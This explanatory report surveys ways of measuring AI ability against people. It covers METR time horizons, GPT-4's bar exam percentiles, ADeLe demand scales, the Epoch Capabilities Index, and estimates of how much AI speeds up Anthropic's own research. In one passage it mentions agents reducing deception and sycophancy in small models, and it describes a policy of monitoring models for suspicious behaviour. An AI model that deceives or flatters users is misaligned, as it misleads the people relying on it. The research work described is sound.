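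The growth rate also matters more than the current horizon for long-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. The horizon would reach one working month after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would take 0.6 years longer, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

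This defense fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Suppose the measured horizon rises from two hours to 32 in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If people actually need only half the estimated time for the longest tasks, the true horizon has risen only to 16 hours, and the doubling time is 5.3 months. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human times. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

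So far, the main forecasts based on the trend have been too cautious. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, although they said it could come in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. A 40-hour horizon in late 2026 is about two doublings short of a month. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a month around the middle of 2027, and even at the old pace of seven months it would do so around the start of 2028. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra considered that prediction much too conservative.

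METR does not claim that the horizon shows how much faster people work with AI. Kwa writes that this would require measuring how long they spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. METR has studied this separately in trials with software developers and in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can do alone, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

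Very long horizons are also hard to define. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do it in an hour. Most projects that take people months involve managers and colleagues, but METR based its 2025 and early 2026 horizons on a suite with no tasks in which a model works with a person. Kwa therefore sees no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback an employee would get from a manager.

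## Placing people and models on one scale

METR's time horizons express a model's ability in hours of human work. Other researchers have tried to show where a model stands among people, either as a percentile or as a level on a scale that people and models share. The result depends heavily on which people they compare the model with. In the best-known case, changing the comparison group cut a model's percentile in half.

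### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The Uniform Bar Exam is half multiple choice and half essays. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and the most common pass mark is 270.

OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the percentile was close to that in a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where 300 points was the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. The table shows GPT-4's approximate percentile in four norm groups.

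| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time takers score below the passing mark of 270, and 62% score below GPT-4. The difference, 31%, is the share who pass but score below GPT-4, which is 45% of the 69% who pass. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, but the paper's results also give 45%.) The last two rows are estimates, because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution and infer their spread from published pass rates.

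GPT-4's score of 298 is also less certain than it looks. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% accuracy, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But accuracy fell to 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and rose to 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. Among people who passed, those two results fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The essay score is even less certain, because the graders, though lawyers, did not report using an official marking guide or having any training in grading bar exams, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. The researchers who ran the exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?*.

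A law firm would want to compare GPT-4 with people who had passed the exam, while a law school might prefer all first-time takers. GPT-4 passes whichever group is chosen, because its score of 298 is above the passing score of 270.

### Rating the questions

Like the OECD, Romero, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think policymakers need comparisons between AI and people, so they tried to make those comparisons more reliable. They wanted a scale on which each level corresponds to a known share of humanity, whichever benchmark the questions come from.

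*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", a method that rates questions by what they require. It has 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, attention and five kinds of knowledge. A rubric for each dimension describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three examples per level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

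A model's ability on a dimension is the level at which it would answer half of the questions correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding many more level 5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

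ADeLe is therefore mostly task-referenced, and a model's score does not change when stronger models or different people take the test. Its rubrics still contain some human references. The levels for academic knowledge run from elementary school to graduate school, and a dimension called Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the task.

Evaluators can predict whether a model will succeed on a question by using the question's demands much like the floors in the earlier three-ability example. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, predictions based on demand levels were more accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks than predictions from the other methods they tried.

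Substitution is a problem here too. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions*, a post by the research group General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a question that asks for the exact distance between two villages and supplies data in several documents. The question seems to require careful reading and calculation, but a model that already knows the distance can answer without doing either.

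### From a sample to the whole world

ADeLe levels do not show how rare an ability is among people. Romero and colleagues define a question's difficulty as

L = −log_B(p)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer has a difficulty of 0, and one that a tenth of humanity can answer has a difficulty of 1. If only 0.5% can answer it, the difficulty is −log₁₀(0.005), or about 2.3.

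Nobody has given such questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues started from existing results. They used two international school tests (PISA and TIMSS), a public set of reasoning puzzles (ICAR), a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and a set of questions that 189 people in the United States and Britain had answered. For each question, they told a language model who had taken the test and what share had answered correctly, then asked it what share of all people would do so.

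In one PISA question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from a formula and the length of his pace, and 19% answered correctly. If the same share of humanity could answer it, the difficulty would be 0.72. If a language model estimated that only 8% could, perhaps because many adults have forgotten their algebra, the difficulty would be 1.10.

The true share for the whole world is unknown, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants or one country's students, and asked how everyone who took the test had done. The table gives the range across the five models. It also gives the result of assuming, without a language model, that everybody did as well as the subgroup.

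| Test | Average error with a language model | Correlation with the true rates | Average error without one | Correlation without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 0.92–0.98 | 6.8 points | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 points | 0.76–0.83 | Not given | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 0.53–0.71 | 12.9 points | 0.83 |

The language models reduced the error by more than a third on ICAR. On TIMSS, only two of the five had a smaller error than the simple assumption, and all five were worse at ranking the questions by difficulty.

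The TIMSS result matters more because its participants better reflect the variety of the world's population. Romero and colleagues found that the estimates worked much better for some countries than others. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group dominated by Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England and Australia. It was about 0.02, no better than guessing, in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They argue that the method is not brittle, because its accuracy falls predictably with cultural distance from the models' training data. Even if they are right, most people live outside the countries where the method worked.

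The real task, estimating results for the world's population, is also harder than the test. In the test, the subgroup was part of the group whose results the model had to estimate, and everyone had taken the same exam. The world's population includes people who never went to school, and the five models gave widely different estimates of how such people would do. DeepSeek V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the TIMSS students' actual success rates by about 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points, so at least one of the five sets of estimates must be badly wrong.

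A logarithmic scale magnifies errors on hard questions. Suppose that 0.5% of people can answer a question and a model estimates 5%. The error is only 4.5 percentage points, close to the average error on ICAR, but it lowers the difficulty from 2.3 to 1.3, making the ability seem ten times as common as it is. Questions that very few people can answer are also the most useful for testing leading AI models, and school tests contain few of them.

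Romero and colleagues partly answer these objections by comparing the world population to the reference used to define the metre, which only has to fix the unit. The first metre was based on a slightly wrong measurement of the Earth, but people could still use it to compare lengths. A flawed estimate of how well the world population performs could likewise give a consistent scale for comparing models. But it would not support a claim that a model does better than 99.5% of people, and claims of that kind are what make a human scale attractive.

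Even a perfect estimate would need careful interpretation, because the world population includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues therefore warn that AI may reach this "human level" more easily than the level of healthy, educated adults.

### Levels that mean different things

ADeLe's original rule of thumb was that about a tenth as many people can answer questions at each level as at the level below, which corresponds to a base of 10. Romero and colleagues checked this by plotting questions' estimated difficulty against their ADeLe levels. If difficulty rises by *m* per level, the fitted base is 10^*m*. For knowledge, *m* was 0.71, so the base is about 5.1. The last column of the table applies each base to a rise of three levels.

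| Dimension or group | Fitted base | Drop in the share of people who succeed, level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | About 5,100-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 130-fold |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | About 32-fold |
| Unusualness of the question | 3.0 | About 27-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | About 5-fold |
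| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | About 4-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2-fold |

If a model scores 4 on both knowledge and comprehension, these figures imply that far fewer people match its knowledge than its comprehension. This is consistent with Romero and colleagues' finding that, once the scales are comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. They do not give the models' recalibrated scores, so it is hard to tell how large the difference is.

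The individual bases are less certain than the general finding that levels are not equivalent. Each comes from a line fitted to at most five averages, and the fit ranges from excellent for forming concepts to very poor for the unusualness of a question. The base for spatial reasoning implies that rising from level 1 to level 4 only halves the number of people who succeed, which is hard to believe. Romero and colleagues left out every question that needed a picture, which may have removed the hardest spatial ones. For social reasoning, higher-level questions came out easier, probably because there were so few of them.

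The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considered the world estimates "too fragile for now" and chose a narrower norm group instead. It used 183 TIMSS questions and the average results of 13- and 14-year-olds to estimate the abilities of a student at about the top 20%. Language models surpassed this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of abilities where the lab could make the comparison. This finding is narrower than a claim about humanity, but it is based on the results of students who took the test.

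### Treating experts as if they were models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, instead estimates benchmark difficulty from AI results. It combines 41 benchmarks and gives models higher scores for doing well on harder ones. A single number can summarise so many tests because benchmark scores are highly correlated, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. But Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number".

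The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collected published human scores to relate the index to human performance. It entered groups of people into an earlier version of the index as though they were models. GPT-5 scored 2.81 on that version's scale, the highest of the models included.

| Group | Score | When leading models reached it |
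|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The groups appear in the expected order only because the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests or simple puzzles that people find easy. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Researchers had mostly given ordinary people the common-sense tests, which were hard for AI, and experts difficult science questions. On the index, ordinary people therefore got credit for succeeding on "hard" tests. When the lab filled some gaps by assuming that experts would get full marks on the easy tests, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. Much of the problem therefore came from missing data,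 but removing the benchmarks also removed abilities on which people were still ahead.

The groups are also very small, most with two to four scores each. The "top performer" is based on two scores, one from the best player in a geography test and one from a mathematician who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The forecast of October 2027 has a 95% interval of only ten months, but this leaves out any uncertainty about where the top performer belongs. In the lab's follow-up later in 2026, the same mathematician appears as a domain expert.

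A commenter objected that the results could not be true in any ordinary sense, because average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests and scored lower than leading models. That result applies to closed-ended questions and does not mean that models can replace the experts. The reply is fair, but readers can easily take the label "domain expert" in the sense the commenter objected to.

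### What one axis loses

People typically solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but score near chance on PhD-level science questions outside their field. Many models do poorly on the puzzles and well on the science questions. Giving people and models one ability score each cannot reproduce both results, because whichever has the higher score should do better on both tests.

The follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), gives every model and human group four abilities instead, and it predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does. At the start of September 2026, its main results were:

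- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, leading models were above every human group. On one set of chemistry questions, for example, the best model scored 81% and experts with PhDs in the field scored 43%.
- On long computer-based tasks, they were just reaching the skilled generalist.
- On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average human but not the experts.

The fourth axis, for older question-answering tests, says little about current models because nobody had run the most relevant tests on them.

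A claim that AI had reached "domain expert" level in 2025 would therefore be true for science questions but not for puzzles. The lab is cautious about the science result, which it thinks reflects how much models can recall across a whole field more than an ability to do research.

Fitting four axes takes far more data than fitting one, and the available scores cover only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, the lab had to require that experts be at least as good as generalists on every ability, so the order of these human groups is partly an assumption. It also assumed that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, leading models were still below the average human on abstract puzzles but closer to passing every group on long tasks.

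The four-axis index also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The lab tried a version in which a test requires every ability, like the floors in the three-ability example, but could not get it to converge. The data are therefore too limited to show when a strength can make up for a missing skill, which is what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities most needs to know.

### Above the human range

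All these scales become less informative as models approach the best people. On Romero and colleagues' scale with a base of 10, a question that only one of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people could answer has a difficulty of about 9.9. A question that nobody can answer has no defined difficulty, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. ADeLe's rubrics could in principle extend to higher levels because they describe questions, but its current questions stop at level 5, so higher scores are extrapolations.

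The problem is broader than these two scales. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that evaluators often cannot tell a system slightly better than the best people from one that is far better. In 1970, grandmasters could have judged a chess program by grading its moves. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Evaluators can easily solve this in chess by having programs play one another, but they cannot do the same for most work because it is not a contest.

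Human grading can make a better system look worse. Suppose radiologists correctly find 100 cancers in a set of scans and miss 20 that no person can see. A model that finds all 120 would appear to have raised 20 false alarms, so only 83% of its positive findings would count as correct. A model that copied the radiologists would score 100%. Following the patients for a year or more would reveal the mistake, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother.

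Manheim accepts that mathematics is different, because people can check a proof that they could not have found. By late 2026, AI systems had proved several conjectures that had been open for decades, and some of the proofs had versions for the proof checker Lean. Such a proof meets a task standard, and confirming it doesn't require an expert average. Calling the achievement superhuman still compares it with what people can do, because the evidence that the problem was hard is that people had failed to solve it. But a problem may also stay open because few people have tried to solve it.

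Other fields allow checks of this kind to different degrees. Accident records can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, although Manheim notes that if the cars are held to the speed limit, the records cannot show how safely they could go faster. Medical recommendations are harder to check. If a model recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will probably refuse to prescribe it, so nobody will find out whether it would have worked. A clinical trial could settle the question, but only if doctors thought the recommendation plausible enough to test.

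## Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next generation of models. If this makes AI improve much faster, every dangerous ability could arrive sooner, leaving less time for testing and safeguards. Researchers have tried to measure AI's contribution by comparing models with people on research problems, by timing people as they work with and without AI, and most recently by estimating how fast the models are improving.

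### From replacing a researcher to doubling progress

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model meets the threshold if it can take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it makes "effective scaling" dramatically faster. Effective scaling includes both growth in computing power and improvements in how efficiently models use it. The first condition is defined by a human job, and the second by a result, however the model achieves it.

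Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version of March 31, turned the two conditions into separate thresholds. As a shortcut, it let Anthropic rule out both by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Models soon became too capable for this test. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at about five hours. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace the entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company liked.

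Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher as a baseline. In the February 24 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company instead asked whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities.

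The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is that the company will "observe or expect double the rate of progress". The rate must be double both the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research and the rate Anthropic would expect without that contribution. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

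The July version also specifies how to treat AI that offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it constant. An uplift trial would count this as a doubling, because it compares progress with and without AI. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because such a trend might continue without speeding up. The threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which better models speed up the development of still better ones, so it can miss a very large contribution from AI.

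### Faster research with the same staff

An AI system can greatly speed up research without being able to replace a researcher. Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, of which 30 go to writing code and analysing results and 10 to choosing the experiments and deciding what they mean. If AI cuts the 30 hours to five, the project takes 15 hours, and the researcher can do about 2.7 times as much, but still has to do the other 10 hours of work. A test that measured only whether the model could do the whole job would miss this speedup. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of large acceleration before full automation.

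The remaining human work also limits the gain. In this example, AI that did the coding instantly would make research only four times as fast. Anthropic's engineers contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reader of a post by Kwa on the subject assumed, for the sake of argument, that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If people had spent half their time on each, even instant coding could at most double the code they produced. On the same assumption, an eightfold increase would mean they had spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding, which is hard to believe. More likely, engineers now write a lot of code that was not worth writing before. That code has some value, but less per line than the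 code they would have written anyway.

In a May 2026 survey, METR made a related distinction by asking people separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more value they produced with it. Someone who uses AI for many small jobs that it does quickly may report a large speedup even though their important project advances only a little.

### RE-Bench and the choice of time limit

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared models directly with researchers on seven machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code for graphics processors run faster. These problems later served as the longest research tasks in METR's first time-horizon suite. Each problem came with a working but poor solution, which scored 0, and the benchmark designers' own strong solution scored 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in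 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong one in 24%.

Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time limit. With two hours in total for each problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents led early because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, while people spent much of their first two hours understanding the problem. Testers could also split an agent's time into several short attempts and keep the best result. This worked well on problems that could be scored quickly and reliably, and one agent wrote graphics code that ran faster than any expert's. But people gained more from extra time because they learned from failed experiments and built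 on partial results. An agent that began with a poor approach often kept using it or made similar mistakes in its next attempt.

These models date from 2024, and METR now finds that the best ones can complete software tasks of about a working week, so RE-Bench's scores are too old to judge current AI. The choice of time limit is still a problem because it can reverse the result. An evaluator who tested only at two hours would have reported that AI was far better than experts at research engineering, and one who tested only at 32 hours would have reported the opposite. Neither result would have measured how much a research team would gain from using the agents. The two-hour result suggests a large benefit if the team's work can be split into short problems with a clear score, but someone would have to split it up first.

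### Developers who were slower than they thought

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 to test how AI affects people's work. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

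Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took about 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

The developers' familiarity with the code is part of the explanation. In METR's separate comparison of maintainers and contractors, the maintainers finished some tasks more than ten times as fast as the contractors, which leaves an AI assistant little to improve. The projects also had high standards, many of them unwritten, so developers spent time checking and correcting the AI's code, and they accepted less than half of what it generated. The developers may have felt faster because they typed less, or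 because waiting for the AI was less tiring than thinking.

The result surprised many people because the same models did well on programming benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and the developers' tasks took about two hours on average, so one might expect it to have helped. But code only has to pass tests to succeed on a benchmark, whereas a maintainer also has to be willing to maintain it for years. The benchmark's task times also came from people who were new to the code. Even if the model could have done a task alone, it would have saved the developer time only if explaining the task and checking the answer took less time than doing it.

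METR's first trial included only sixteen developers, working on projects they knew well, so it does not represent programmers in general, and AI tools have improved greatly since. METR began a larger study in August 2025. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR has little confidence in either estimate. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably report how long each task took.

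Leaving out the tasks where people most want AI probably understates its benefit. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than in early 2025, though its data are only weak evidence of how much. As in the biology trials, the main difficulty is now the control group, in this case because developers who depend on AI will not give it up for an experiment.

Surveys avoid this problem but reintroduce the one the 2025 trial exposed. Anthropic surveyed its staff about their use of Claude Opus 4.6 and used the answers in its February risk report to argue that the model could not automate research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but for other reasons, including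 its own tests.

### Better at testing ideas than at judging them

By the summer of 2026, AI agents could do some research that was once a specialist's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

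In the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) published *TASTE*, a test of whether models can tell good safety research proposals from weaker ones. The model picks the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match the labels on at least 55 of the 92 pairs (60%) about 4% of the time, so the best model's score was only just distinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

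*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and people reach only 77%, so some of the disagreement may be a matter of opinion. It also doesn't establish which proposals would have produced useful results. The results therefore don't show that AI has no judgment about research. Still, the models tested are far ahead of earlier ones at programming and mathematics but apparently no better at this task, so general progress does not seem to improve it automatically.

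The two August results are consistent. The ten faults were measurable and the target models were small, so the agents could try many methods and keep whichever worked. An agent with poor research taste loses little by testing a bad idea that takes an hour. If each idea needs a month and a large share of the company's computing power, someone has to choose which ones to test before seeing any results. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of such projects, each with one good and one bad, and can run only one from each pair. It would run 77 good projects if the person or model choosing were right 77% of the time, compared with 60 at an accuracy of 60%.

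The same weakness appeared in METR's November tests, in which models designed evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. According to Newsroom America, developers find it harder to train models in skills such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

An average of these abilities would be a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. The speedup depends on how much of the work consists of running cheap, measurable experiments, and how far companies can reorganise the rest to resemble such experiments.

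### Measuring the pace of progress

A company can also judge whether AI is speeding up its research by measuring how fast its models improve. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of this kind for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at the company for eleven weeks. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

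METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how much the estimate varies.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
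| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.9 figure also relies on internal models the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but that argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

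Measuring progress directly avoids several problems with the earlier methods. It depends on whether the next models turn out better, regardless of whether the current ones have good research taste or engineers feel faster. However, Lewis's objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units applies here too. If points on the index have become easier to gain, it will show an acceleration that did not happen. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, on which models have improved most. Twice the progress on these tasks could be accompanied by much less progress on setting a research direction.

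### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Faster AI progress does not prove that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023 onward. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. People invented that technique, so the industry accelerated without AI doing much of the research.

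METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that companies also use computing power to test ideas, and that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has every reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

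(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labor includes work done by AI. When Tadepalli allows for a matching increase in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

Suppose that AI quadruples effective labor and the company also quadruples its research compute. The extra labor alone makes software progress 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), the extra compute alone makes it 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45), and together they make it four times as fast. If labor and compute are counted separately, AI accounts for a little over half of the speedup. But if the company bought the compute only because AI had given its researchers so many more experiments to run, AI accounts for all of it, because neither increase would have happened without AI. Tadepalli and METR could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about AI's share. Tadepalli's method is more useful to a regulator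 because it shows what a limit on research compute could achieve even if AI labor kept growing.

Another check is to calculate how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to double. In the July policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which gives 9-fold effective scaling. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, or 81-fold effective scaling. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years, so software progress must be three times as fast.

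Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labor it would take to triple the speed of software progress. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, speed rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace for several months might by now require about ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about twelvefold.

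Cotra finds ten and twelve surprisingly close, but their agreement is weak support. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by as much as METR's developers did in 2025, the true figure would be about eight, and nobody knows whether the error is still that size. The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that making researchers' work four times as fast would raise the pace of AI progress by a factor of about 1.75. Its best guess at the time was that AI had sped up researchers' work by a factor of only about 1.55. Either that guess was far too low, AI's help grew very quickly afterward, or something besides AI accounts for more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

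The strongest evidence might settle this, but it is not public. Although METR was free to publish its main conclusions, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra, who did not see the unredacted version, the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR says much of the hidden evidence allows several interpretations, which makes the redactions more serious because outsiders cannot judge whether they would have reached the same one. METR's judgment still carries some weight because, according to Mowshowitz, the group had not expected to find much acceleration.

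### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's August risk report put AI's acceleration of AI research at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold of two by July 15. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July 15, but Cotra, reading METR's assessment in November, thought that it had. METR's estimate had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which was too wide to show whether Anthropic had passed the threshold. Arguing over which side of it Anthropic was on in July achieves little, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in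 either figure.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses a single model while the filing assesses where the company's research is going.

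Expectations are worth counting because a model's benchmark scores reflect research that its developers finished before training it, and it takes several models to establish a trend. If research doubled in speed today, the scores might not confirm it until much of the extra progress had already happened. Anthropic admitted in a November 2 filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. Acting on a forecast also fits the purpose of the threshold, since the policy responds to it with measures that take time to build, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models.

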